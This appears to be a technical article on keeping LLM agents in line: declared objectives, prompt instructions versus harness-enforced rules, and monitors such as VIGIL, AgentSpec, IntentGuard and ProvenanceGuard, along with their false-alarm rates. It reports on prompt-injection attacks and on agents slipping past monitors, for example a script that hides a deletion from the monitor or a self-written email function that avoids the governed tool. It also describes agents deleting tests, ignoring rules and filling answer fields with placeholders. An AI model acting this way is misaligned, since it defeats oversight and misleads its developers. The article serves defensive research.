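With Anthropic's models, a declared confidence of 7 would therefore satisfy the grammar. The interface also doesn't enforce minimum or maximum text lengths, such as the shell tool's 20 characters for a reason or the IDP's 500 for a goal, so the harness has to check these limits after generation.

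Refusals and truncated outputs are exceptions to both companies' guarantees. When a model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal need not follow the schema. OpenAI reports the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason but sends it with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so a harness that checks only the status code will miss it. If the output reaches the token limit, the record may be incomplete. In both cases the harness should treat the declaration as missing and run no tool call.

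Anthropic lets a developer combine a schema for the model's answers with strict schemas for its tools, but in the company's example the model may call a tool before it returns the JSON answer. If only the answer schema requires a declaration, the declaration could be missing at the steps where the agent acts. Developers can close this gap by adding the declaration's fields to each tool's arguments, although Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request.

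Neither company promises that the contents are correct. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, from a smaller provider, advises developers to define fallbacks for missing data, such as 0 for an amount that does not apply. In a declaration, `null` is safer because a harness could treat a confidence of 0 as an actual estimate.

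### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Writing a record at every step might make an agent worse at the task itself, a concern Tam and colleagues raised in 2024. They compared plain text with increasingly strict JSON, XML and YAML requirements on three reasoning tasks: grade-school maths (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several words (Last Letter) and tracking objects through a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). Stricter requirements generally lowered the scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in plain text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49% when it also specified a schema. On classification tasks, stricter requirements often raised scores, perhaps because JSON mode narrowed the range of possible answers.

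In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software. He found that the prompts in the original experiments were not comparable. For example, one prompt for the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" but did not mention JSON or the fields. Kurt wrote new prompts and reran Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was higher with constrained decoding than without it on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

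A month later, Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* confirmed the pattern for Llama but not for GPT-4o mini. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini solved 93% of the Shuffled Objects problems in plain text and 66% under constrained decoding. Without examples, it solved 95% and 90%, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the prompt. Castillo also noticed that Kurt's unconstrained prompts had asked for JSON in two of the three tasks. In those two tasks, Kurt had therefore measured the effect of masking but not the effect of requiring a format.

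In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it in software. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, the six open-weight models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. A significant effect appeared in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The prompt alone was enough to produce it in 36 of these, and the other three showed it only under enforcement. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format, so better decoding software could recover only a small part of it.

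Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues let each model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call. Accuracy was significantly higher than with a single formatted answer in 42 of the 72 combinations and significantly lower in two. Letting the model think before it answered helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11.

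Two months later, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reported a large loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that had shown none. On hard competition maths, it scored 89% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 53% with JSON. The schema and the token limit explain most of the contradiction. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas with a reasoning field and an answer field, whereas Fan's had separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, verified steps and the answer. Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON outputs. With 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84%, and in a separate run with a single reasoning field, Haiku showed no loss.

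Truncation does not explain every drop, since GPT-4o mini fell from 62% to 34% without hitting the limit once. Fan suggests that keeping track of brackets, quotes and field types competes with the reasoning when a model is near the edge of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without JSON, which fits that explanation, but later reruns with the same large schema gave only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes these lower scores to changes in the provider's service, which nobody outside the company can verify. On 133 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96% to 91%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Fan did not test constrained decoding, so the results apply only to requesting a format and to the structure of the interface.

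Fan found that GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 10% when the interface forced it to answer through a tool call, compared with 60% in free text. In the forced calls, the model wrote only the tool's arguments, with no visible reasoning beforehand. A developer who puts the declaration in a tool call should therefore let the model write or think before the call.

All these experiments used separate questions or writing tasks, and none measured an agent that declares its objective over 40 steps. They suggest that a short declaration reduces a capable model's performance only slightly if the model can reason first and has enough tokens. For a small model with a record as long as the IDP's, the developer should measure the effect on the actual task.

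### The order of the fields

In Tam and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly on the Last Letter task in JSON mode. Every output gave the answer before the reason, so the model was in effect answering without any reasoning.

In a declaration, the agent should therefore note what it has observed before it commits to a status:

```json
{
  "evidence": "Edited the leap-day code; date test not rerun since",
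  "status": "unknown",
  "confidence": 0.5
}
```

OpenAI's interface generates fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional `evidence` field comes after a required `status` field even if the schema lists `evidence` first. The simplest solution is to make every field required. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

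Field order matters less for models that think before they answer. Anthropic does not apply the grammar to this thinking, so the model can reason freely before it writes the first field. It may also choose an action while thinking, in which case even an objective at the top of the record describes a decision already made.

### What a valid record proves

Validation checks only that the required fields are present and that their contents have a permitted type or value. A valid record can therefore contain false information, including a declared objective that differs from the one driving the agent's behaviour.

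Lee and colleagues found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% across the open-weight models they tested, while accuracy fell slightly. In one extreme case, enforcing an XML grammar lowered GPT-5.4 nano's score on competition maths by 59 percentage points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which the grammar accepted because the field could contain any text.

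Constrained decoding also removes a possible warning sign. If only the prompt specifies the form, an agent that has lost track of its instructions may start producing malformed records, which the harness will detect. Under constrained decoding, the same agent keeps producing well-formed records, so a long series of them is no evidence that the run is going well.

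## Instructions in the prompt and rules in the harness

To stop the date-parsing agent from deleting tests, a developer can write "do not delete tests" in the prompt, or program the harness to refuse any tool call that deletes one. The instruction makes the model less likely to propose a deletion. The rule determines whether a proposed deletion takes effect. If the model proposes a deletion with probability *p* and the harness catches a share *c* of such proposals, the test disappears with probability

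*p* × (1 − *c*).

An instruction can lower *p*, but nothing outside the model keeps *p* at zero. A rule raises *c* to 1 for the kinds of deletion that the harness recognises and leaves it at 0 for all others.

### Policies on paths

The policy function that Kaptein and colleagues propose makes this difference precise. In symbols, it is

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the path so far, *s*\* the proposed action and Σ the state of the organisation, and the result is the probability of a violation. For the ban on deleting tests, the function returns 1 if *s*\* removes a test file and 0 otherwise, whatever the path. A rule such as "run the tests before publishing the repair" needs the path as well, because the function must find out whether *P* contains a test run since the last edit.

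Access control is the special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. It can deny an agent all use of email, but it cannot deny email only to an agent that has already read the customer database. A prompt does not fit the definition at all, because it evaluates nothing. It makes some paths more likely than others and leaves every path open. (The paper's abstract does list prompts among the special cases, but the body of the paper says that prompting is "not a case at all", which agrees with the definition.)

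When several policies apply to one action, the harness combines their results into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten policies each return 0.1, *v* is 0.65, so many policies with low scores can together block an action that none of them would block alone. The formula assumes that the violations are independent and that the scores are real probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation returns severity scores, which nobody has yet compared with actual rates of violation. The implementation belongs to Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that organisations need such an engine, which they support only with argument.

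Their distinction between voluntary and enforced compliance is still useful. Compliance is voluntary if the agent calls the policy engine and could skip the call, and enforced if no action can execute without passing through the engine. A prompt that tells the agent to consult a policy tool before every deletion therefore produces voluntary compliance, however strict the tool is.

### Four arrangements in order of force

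A declared objective can enter the run in ways that constrain the agent to very different degrees. The table starts with the weakest.

| Arrangement | What the harness guarantees | How the agent could still delete the test |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks the agent to state its objective | Nothing | Delete it, with or without a statement |
| The decoder makes the objective field compulsory | The record has an objective field | Write any objective and delete it |
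| The harness checks the declaration | No tool call runs under an objective that fails the check | Declare the step-1 objective and delete it |
| The harness checks the action or its effect | No deletion that the check recognises stands | Use a route that the check does not cover |

Requiring the agent to fill in an objective field restricts its actions no more than asking for an objective in the prompt does. Constrained decoding ensures that every record includes an objective, but the agent can still make any tool call it could make before. If the stated objective influences the call, it does so as text, just as a prompt does. The harness would run a deletion whether the objective was required or only requested.

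If the harness checks only the declaration, whether a tool call runs depends on what the agent writes, so an unfaithful declaration still passes. Only a check on the action or its effect works without the agent's cooperation.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for checks on actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a consequence. For the date-parsing agent, a rule might read:

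```
rule @keep_tests
trigger
  PythonREPL
check
  deletes_test_file
enforce
  stop
end
```

When the agent tries to run Python code, the harness evaluates `deletes_test_file`, a function that the developer has to supply, and ends the run if the function returns true. Instead of `stop`, the rule can have the harness ask a person (`user_inspection`), carry out a fixed action (`invoke_action`) or prompt the model to reconsider (`llm_self_examine`). With the last option, the harness interrupts the agent but the model decides what to do next, so the rule still depends on how the model responds to a prompt, even though it looks like the strongest arrangement in the table.

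### A rule obeyed at 99% of steps

Small failure rates accumulate for obedience as they do for valid outputs. If an agent obeys an instruction at 99% of steps, independently at each one, the chance that it gets through 200 steps without a violation is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so 87% of runs contain at least one. For even half the runs to stay clean, the agent would have to obey at about 99.65% of steps.

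Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Most give the agent no reason to delete a test, and a reason arises mainly when a repair keeps failing. If the harness has shortened the conversation and the instruction was lost, the agent may violate it repeatedly from then on. Compliance also differs between runs. If half of the runs had perfect compliance and the other half complied at 98% of steps, the average would still be 99%, but 51% of all runs would have no violations.

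Repeated trials of the same tasks show this kind of clustering. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a GPT-4o mini agent five times on each of 50 airline customer-service tasks, and it succeeded in 29.6% of runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded in all five runs on only 0.2% of the tasks, but it did so on 8%. Although these results cover whole runs rather than steps, they suggest that success rates differ widely between tasks, which a single average doesn't show. The 13% is therefore only an illustration, and a developer who wants the real figure has to count clean runs.

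### Channels that a rule does not cover

Unlike an instruction in the prompt, a harness rule works every time on the channels it covers and never on the others, so an agent that finds a gap can use it at every step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own monitor, which reads the agent's tool calls. A policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py` that wrote the archive and deleted the file, so the monitor received a single tool call that showed neither action.

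Agents that can write code can create such gaps themselves. Kaptein and colleagues mention an agent that bypasses the email tool that the harness governs by writing its own function for sending email. They would keep such agents in a sandbox, since no policy can evaluate an action that never reaches it. For the date parser, comparing the list of test files before and after each step closes most of these routes at once.

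If the harness checks only tool calls, an agent can still disclose confidential information in its final message to the user. A broken check can also leave a gap. Reddy and colleagues built gates that let a call through if the gate itself crashed, which avoids false refusals. Kaptein and colleagues want the harness to block everything after such a crash wherever regulation requires a guarantee.

The prompt instruction "Do not delete tests" covers every way of deleting them, whether by shell command, script or connected file editor, though the agent may not follow it.

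### Experiments with prompted and enforced rules

*AgentSpec* tests enforcement on an agent with no competing rule in its prompt. Wang and colleagues gave a simulated household robot hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the tasks in the category for breaking and dropping things and 69% of those in the category for property damage. With enforced rules written from descriptions of the risks, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The experiments did not test the same rules as prompt instructions, so they do not show how much enforcement adds to a prompt.

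In *VIGIL*, Li and colleagues compare monitors on 152 recorded runs they collected, 72 of which violated a written policy, often through the order of several harmless-looking calls. Their monitor, also called VIGIL, uses a language model to translate the policy into logical conditions on the whole run, which a solver then checks. It found 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 runs without violations. AgentSpec's rules, which Li and colleagues describe as judging one pending action at a time, found 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms. On a second set of runs, where a single call was usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL found 99% of violations and AgentSpec found 97%.

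These figures support including the path, but only for rules that depend on it. AgentSpec's definition lets a condition use the run's history as input, so part of the gap may come from how Li and colleagues applied AgentSpec.

Li and colleagues also found agents ignoring written rules when no attacker was involved. In 216 runs with published "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts for a kind of task), they confirmed 34 violations. Some came from gaps in the instructions, but in others the agents broke plainly stated rules. For example, a Databricks skill included an instruction to stop immediately if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The agent's version check did not return the required result, but it continued anyway.

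A controlled test of enforcement needs the same policy in the prompt in both conditions, with enforcement in only one. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers under a company's written policy. They translated the policies into Datalog, a logic language for querying facts, and ran every task four times per model and condition. The scores are average task success.

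| Domain and agent | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Retail, GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Retail, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 87.3% |

In the airline domain, nearly all of the average gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which the harness blocked at least one action. Success in those combinations rose by 31 percentage points. The gains in retail were small, perhaps because many of the retail tools already reject forbidden requests. Reddy and colleagues give the same explanation for their own retail test, where gates brought no improvement.

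Enforcement can raise task success because a forbidden change often ruins the task. In the airline tasks, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even one the policy protects, and returns no error. Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of such tools, and GPT-4o mini's success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

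They caution that a refusal also includes a message explaining the reason, so part of the gain may come from giving the agent better information at the right moment. They did not test whether a more forceful prompt would work as well. In one of their tasks, the customer lies about the facts. The check reads the database, but the agent believes the customer, so a more forceful statement of a rule it already knows probably would not help.

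Success rates measure policy violations only indirectly. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counted violations on the same benchmark, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that had the policy in its prompt. With enforcement, violations fell from 234 of 353 state-changing calls to 3 of 116 in the airline domain, and from 31% to 7% of such calls in retail. The airline baseline of 66% depends on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 37%. The preprint comes from a company, Corners, and the small model may be worse at following a policy than the larger ones that Palumbo and colleagues tested.

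### How much the prompt does

Most of these experiments don't test the agent without a policy, so they can't show how much the prompt contributes. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) includes this condition. In episodes designed to provoke a violation, Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call 98.5% of the time when it had not seen the policy and 14.8% of the time when the policy was in its prompt. A separately trained guard model lowered the rate to 8.2%. In these results, putting the policy in the prompt prevented far more violations than the guard model did.

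However, the effect of a prompt varies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a drop from 95% to 41% in risky cases when the prompt contained the rules but the agent lacked facts it needed to apply them, such as details about the people or data involved. In *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of agents that respond to security incidents, the same policy text made violations slightly less common for GPT-5.2 and much more common for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers should therefore measure compliance again when they change the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

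Prompts can also express requirements that no predicate captures. A capable model can interpret "Repair the cause of the failure, and don't write code that recognises the test", but a developer would struggle to write it as a function that returns true or false. Such attempts tend to lose the qualification that made the rule sensible. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rule against pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, and the rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. One of VIGIL's false alarms arose because the translated rule omitted the word "bulk" and so blocked a change to a single calendar entry.

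Literal enforcement can make a task impossible. Yu and colleagues found that "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the two tools for authenticating users. Their software checks for such contradictions by comparing each rule with the tool definitions, and only 10 of 79 candidate airline rules passed its checks. Handwritten rules also need testing. In an audit by Reddy and colleagues, only 2 of the 42 refusals by a baggage-fee gate were correct. Replaying new rules over recorded runs, without blocking anything, reveals many of these errors before they disrupt real work.

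Long tasks are another reason to leave room for judgement. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games in runs of about a thousand model calls, and a language model judged that between 96% and 100% of a sample of their operations served the assigned goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its own initial plan fell from 100% to 91% in the last quarter of the run, mostly because it was doing useful work that came up after it wrote the plan. A harness that enforced the plan would have blocked that work.

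### Restating the goal without a check

A declaration at every step also repeats the objective in the model's context. If this repetition alone improved adherence, a contract would have some value even when the harness checked nothing. Several experiments test reminders of this kind, but in most of them the text comes from the harness rather than the agent.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models. The standard prompt contained a plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. In one of eight conditions, the harness repeated the plan every five steps. The agents then departed from it less often and resolved more problems, although nothing enforced the plan. A poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan.

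Palumbo and colleagues tested a reminder of the user's request and an enforced policy on the same tasks. They ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents and messages contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The reminder repeated the request after every batch of tool results. The policy checked, among other things, whether the user had asked for an action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source.

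| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| Reminder | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Enforced policy | 1.7% | 57.3% |
| Both | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The reminder improved both security and usefulness, but one attack in seven still succeeded. The policy stopped nearly all attacks, but agents completed far fewer tasks under it. Adding the reminder to the policy raised task completion slightly.

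Extra reminders can make an agent perform worse. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second model that keeps notes on the agent's run and decides when the agent needs one. Agents did worse when this model had to issue a reminder at every step or when the agents could always see all the notes. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), adding rules to the prompt of an agent that already had a verifier reduced its invalid actions to 4.7%, but the agent completed fewer tasks and took longer.

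*EdgeBench* (2026) comes closest to testing a goal that the agent writes itself. In one setting, the harness prompted the agent to write a goal at the start of a 12-hour task, keep it active and mark it complete only after validation. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 26.1 to 31.8, and GPT-5.5's from 42.6 to 43.1. The gains were uneven across tasks, and the setting tested more than a reminder of the goal because it also required validation.

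Unlike a fixed goal, an objective that the agent rewrites at every step can become wrong and then mislead the model at later steps. Once the date-parsing agent has declared "make the test suite pass" at step 40, for example, that sentence enters the next prompt. A developer who wants to remind the model of its goal should have the harness send the stored specification instead. Under the contract sketched earlier for this task, the harness sends the specification again only when the declared objective omits a limit, which avoids repeating it at the other steps.

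## Comparing a declaration with the task and with the action

A rule such as "hold the tool call if the declared objective omits a limit" requires the harness to recognise that a limit is missing. The harness therefore has to compare texts and actions at every step, before the tool call runs. For the date-parsing task, the check could look like this:

```
before the run
    store the specification S as version 1

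at every step
    receive the declaration D and the proposed action A
    if D is missing or malformed:  request it again
    write D and A to the log
    if A breaks a limit in S:      refuse A and name the limit
    if D does not agree with S:    hold A, send S, request a new D
    if A does not serve D:         hold A, request a new A or D
    otherwise:                     run A, compare the files before
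                                   and after, log the result

after three failed attempts at one step
    pause the run and call the developer
```

The harness tests the action against the limits first because ordinary code can do this and because nothing the agent declares can excuse a violation. Haryanto uses the same order and adds a step that updates the evidence before each check. If the agent justified an edit with a test result from before its previous edit, the harness would mark that result as stale and not rely on it. If the judging model raises any objection, the algorithm halts the agent and sends the objection to the named person, so the model cannot permanently reject an action.

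The next two comparisons depend on the meaning of a text, and a harness can get them wrong in both directions.

### The declared goal against the specification

The simplest method uses a fixed list of goals. The schema might permit `repair-date-parser` and `publish-repair`, and the harness would test whether the declared identifier equals the one in the specification. This test is exact and takes almost no computation, but it would miss the change at step 40, because "make the test suite pass" is not on the list and an agent with that aim would probably declare `repair-date-parser` as the nearest value. An extra value `other`, similar to `unknown` in the status field, would let the agent report an unlisted goal in an accompanying text field.

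The harness can measure the similarity of goals written in free text with a common measure called the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either text. The table compares three objectives with the specification "Correct the date parser so that the failing test passes, without changing the public interface or deleting tests". The comparison counts singular and plural forms as the same word, and also "pass" and "passes".

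| Declared objective | Similarity | Agrees with the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| "Make the test suite pass" | 3/17 = 0.18 | No, it omits both limits and widens the aim |
| "Repair how the library reads dates; keep all tests and leave its API alone" | 3/26 = 0.12 | Yes |
| The specification with the word "without" removed | 14/15 = 0.93 | No, it reverses both limits |

No threshold works here, because the only acceptable objective has the lowest score. Comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, would probably give the faithful paraphrase a higher score. But the third objective differs from the specification by a single word, so its embedding could still be very close to the specification's.

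A judge model, a second language model that compares the two texts, can take scope into account if it is prompted to. *IntentGuard* (Cong, Qiao and colleagues) uses a judge to compare an agent's plan with the user's task, with instructions to focus only on "unrelated or conflicting objectives". A judge with that instruction could easily accept "make the test suite pass", since this objective is related to the task and contradicts nothing in it. It would be better to instruct the judge to check whether the declared objective preserves each limit, and then to identify what the objective would permit that the specification forbids. At step 40, the judge should find that both limits are missing and that the agent could delete the test.

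An agent that still respects both limits might declare the same shortened objective, so the algorithm requests a new declaration at this point instead of ending the run.

### The declared goal against the action

Sato's IDP includes a procedure called commitment verification, which is supposed to test whether an agent's action matches its declared intent. It relies on a fixed order of events:

1. The harness signs the complete declaration and writes it to the log.
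2. It evaluates the request against the organisation's rules.
3. It executes the action and logs the change, or logs the refusal.
4. It logs the result.
5. If it executed an action, it logs whether that action matched the declaration.

No change may appear in the log without an earlier declaration for the same step.

Sato defines the match in the last event as exact equality between the `requested_action` string in the declaration and the action name in the record of the change. Suppose that at step 41 the agent declares the full, correct goal from step 1 and requests `repo:file:delete`. If the rules permit the request and the harness deletes the date test, both strings are `repo:file:delete` and the log records a match, even though the harness never compares the deletion with the declared goal.

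The organisation's rules don't fill this gap by default. Sato lists the fields that the harness must make available to these rules, including the type of reasoning, the confidence and the number of earlier refusals, but not the declared goal. An action name may also leave out important details. Deleting a temporary file and deleting the date test have the same action name unless the organisation defines separate ones.

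Commitment verification can still detect when a harness executed something other than the declared action, or when an agent's tool call and declaration named different actions. It does so only afterwards, through a warning in the log. Sato also defines a partial match for names that differ in how specific they are. The example uses a wildcard, `atp:booking:*`, although the draft elsewhere requires the harness to reject wildcards as malformed.

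To test the goal itself, the harness has to check whether the action, with its arguments, would help achieve the declared objective. Code can do this in a few cases, such as a `collect-info` command that writes to a file. Otherwise the harness needs a judge model again.

### Two systems called IntentGuard

Two unrelated systems with the same name use an agent's stated intent to protect it from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, which has the model list every instruction it intends to follow. To find where each instruction came from, the software slides a window half as long as the instruction across the prompt and marks the places where the word overlap exceeds 0.7. If a marked place lies in untrusted text, such as a tool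 result, the software either alerts the user or removes the passage and runs the model again.

The main experiments used the second response. The strongest attack, PAIR, used a language model to repeatedly refine the injected text against the defence.

| Qwen3-32B agent | Without IntentGuard | With IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful PAIR attacks | 72.3% | 9.2% |
| Mind2Web, successful PAIR attacks | 100% | 8.5% |
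| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Mind2Web, tasks completed without an attack | 84.0% | 81.0% |

Word overlap traced instructions about as well as embeddings did and took less than a third of the time. Word overlap works here because the model repeats each instruction nearly word for word. An objective that the agent declared in its own words would be harder to trace, as the similarity scores for the date parser suggest.

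The timing of the list also mattered. The software prompted the model for a list at the start of its reasoning and a revised one at the end. About 30% of PAIR attacks on AgentDojo succeeded with only the first prompt, slightly under 20% with only the second, and less than 10% with both. Kang and colleagues observed that attackers often persuade a model to change its mind while it reasons. An objective the agent declares before reasoning may therefore be out of date when it chooses a tool call.

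Kang and colleagues also tested whether the lists were accurate. During PAIR attacks on AgentDojo, the agent carried out 30.2% of all instructions, counting both the user's and the attacker's. More than a third of those it carried out (10.9% of all instructions) were missing from its list, so no comparison based on the list could have caught them.

This IntentGuard checks where a goal came from, so it would probably accept the step-40 objective, "make the test suite pass". The agent produced that objective by shortening its own task, without any text from an attacker.

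IntentGuard, by Cong and colleagues, compares the agent's plan with the task. The harness stores the user's request and passes it word for word to two gates, so paraphrasing can't introduce errors. At the plan gate, a judge model aborts the task if the plan is malicious and requests a new plan if it departs from the request. The agent may rewrite its plan twice before the harness ends the task. Before each action, the tool gate rates the tool from its description, then examines the latest tool calls together to catch harmful sequences.

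On Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated tasks and attacks, IntentGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o agent from 71.5% to 6.2%. It also lowered the agent's success rate without an attack from 79.0% to 75.8%. The average run increased from 11.2 to 16.4 seconds and from 3.4 to 10.5 model requests.

Most of the protection came from comparing the plan with the request. In a separate test with one simple type of attack, 4.8% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The rate rose to 26.3% when Cong and colleagues removed only this comparison, and to 8.3% when they removed the whole tool gate instead.

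These results may not carry over to the date-parsing agent. An injected task usually has little to do with the user's request, whereas the step-40 objective is a slightly wider version of the real one. In system administration, the tested domain most similar to coding, the tested agent completed only 3.5% of its tasks under attack with either IntentGuard or a prompt-based defence. Cong and colleagues suspect that intent is harder to extract from tasks that consist of commands. Their plan gate runs only at the start and after a rewrite, so a plan that passes at step 1 is not compared with the request again at step 40. If the agent declared its objective at every step, the gate could check each declaration throughout the run.

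### Tracing a tool call to its evidence

A harness can rely less on stated intent by checking what in the agent's context supports the proposed call. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which does this in three stages.

| Stage | Condition for permitting the call | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The tool suits a subtask that contributes to the user's request | The user wants to request $30, and the agent calls the tool for sending money |
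| Parameters | The call addresses the subtask, and each value follows from the request or earlier results | The user says $30, and the agent enters $300 |
| Interpretation | No different call has equally good support | The user says to "handle" payment requests, and the agent pays them |

The parameter stage exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. The system also skips tools that only read information. At the interpretation stage, the judge model does not receive the proposed call, so it cannot simply justify what the agent has already chosen.

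She and her colleagues compared the system with a simple judge that received definitions of the three failures and decided in a single step. They averaged the results over 11 language models used as judges. On runs from Agent-SafetyBench that contained a misaligned action, the simple judge missed 44.3%. A single prompt that asked for evidence at each of the three levels lowered this to 14.7%, and the full three-stage system lowered it to 2.1%. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, the share of missed runs fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and the system intervened in 13.0% of successful runs, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge. The wording and structure of the judge's questions therefore greatly affect how well it performs, which also matters for comparing goals.

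ProvenanceGuard uses one kind of declaration, the subtask, which it takes from the agent's plan. The benchmark runs did not include such plans, so GPT-5 inferred each subtask from the context and the proposed call. A subtask inferred from a call will nearly always fit that call. A real agent's declaration could be vaguer or wrong, and the experiments don't show how well the system would work with such declarations. The runs were also short, at just over two steps on average.

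The first two stages might not flag the deletion at step 41. In the implementation She and colleagues describe, the first stage compares the tool only with the agent's subtask, and a file-deletion tool suits the subtask "remove the failing test". The file's path also appears in the test output. The interpretation stage would therefore have to flag the deletion. But several different edits could usually repair a parser, so a harness that required a single supported action would also block good repairs.

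*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) points out that evidence can also be relevant without having the authority to settle a decision. Suppose a comment in the test file reads "delete this test if it still fails". The comment supports both the choice of tool and the path, but whoever wrote it may have no authority over the task. The audit examines such cases by changing only the authority of a statement's source while keeping the task, the statement and its position the same. A harness that traces calls to evidence needs similar distinctions, so that test output may supply a file's path but only the specification can authorise deleting the file.

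### False alarms

Divergent steps are likely to be rare, so even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a harness checks 10,000 steps, 50 of which are divergent. If the check catches 90% of the divergent steps and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it flags 45 divergent steps and 199 that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
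| Other steps | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alerts, or 18%, are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of divergent steps, *c* the share of these that the check catches and *f* the rate of false alarms on other steps, the share of correct alerts is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Catching every divergent step would raise it only to 20%. Reducing the false alarms from 2% to 0.45% would raise it to 50%.

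If the harness automatically blocked every flagged action, it would stop about 4.4 legitimate actions for each divergent one (199 / 45). A 40-step run with no divergence would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. Blocking would still be worthwhile if the average divergent action did at least 4.4 times as much harm as an unnecessary block. That is plausible for publishing a broken release, but not for an edit that the harness can undo.

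The harness can also check only the steps that change something. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 steps do, and all 50 divergent steps are among them. The same check then produces 39 false alarms, and 54% of its alerts are correct. The harness should still check some reads, because otherwise it would miss an agent that reads confidential files without a good reason.

A second check on flagged steps would also help. If it confirms 90% of the correct alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 41 correct and 20 false alerts remain. This assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both use the same model and similar questions.

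This problem can be hard to see in published results because benchmarks contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary work. In She and colleagues' data from Agent-SafetyBench, 148 of 182 runs were misaligned. If only one run in 200 were misaligned, ProvenanceGuard's rates on WorkBench would give about 41 correct alerts in 10,000 runs, along with nearly 1,300 interventions in the other 9,950. Some of those interventions might be justified, since a successful run can still rest on a guess about an unclear request, but someone would have to deal with all of them.

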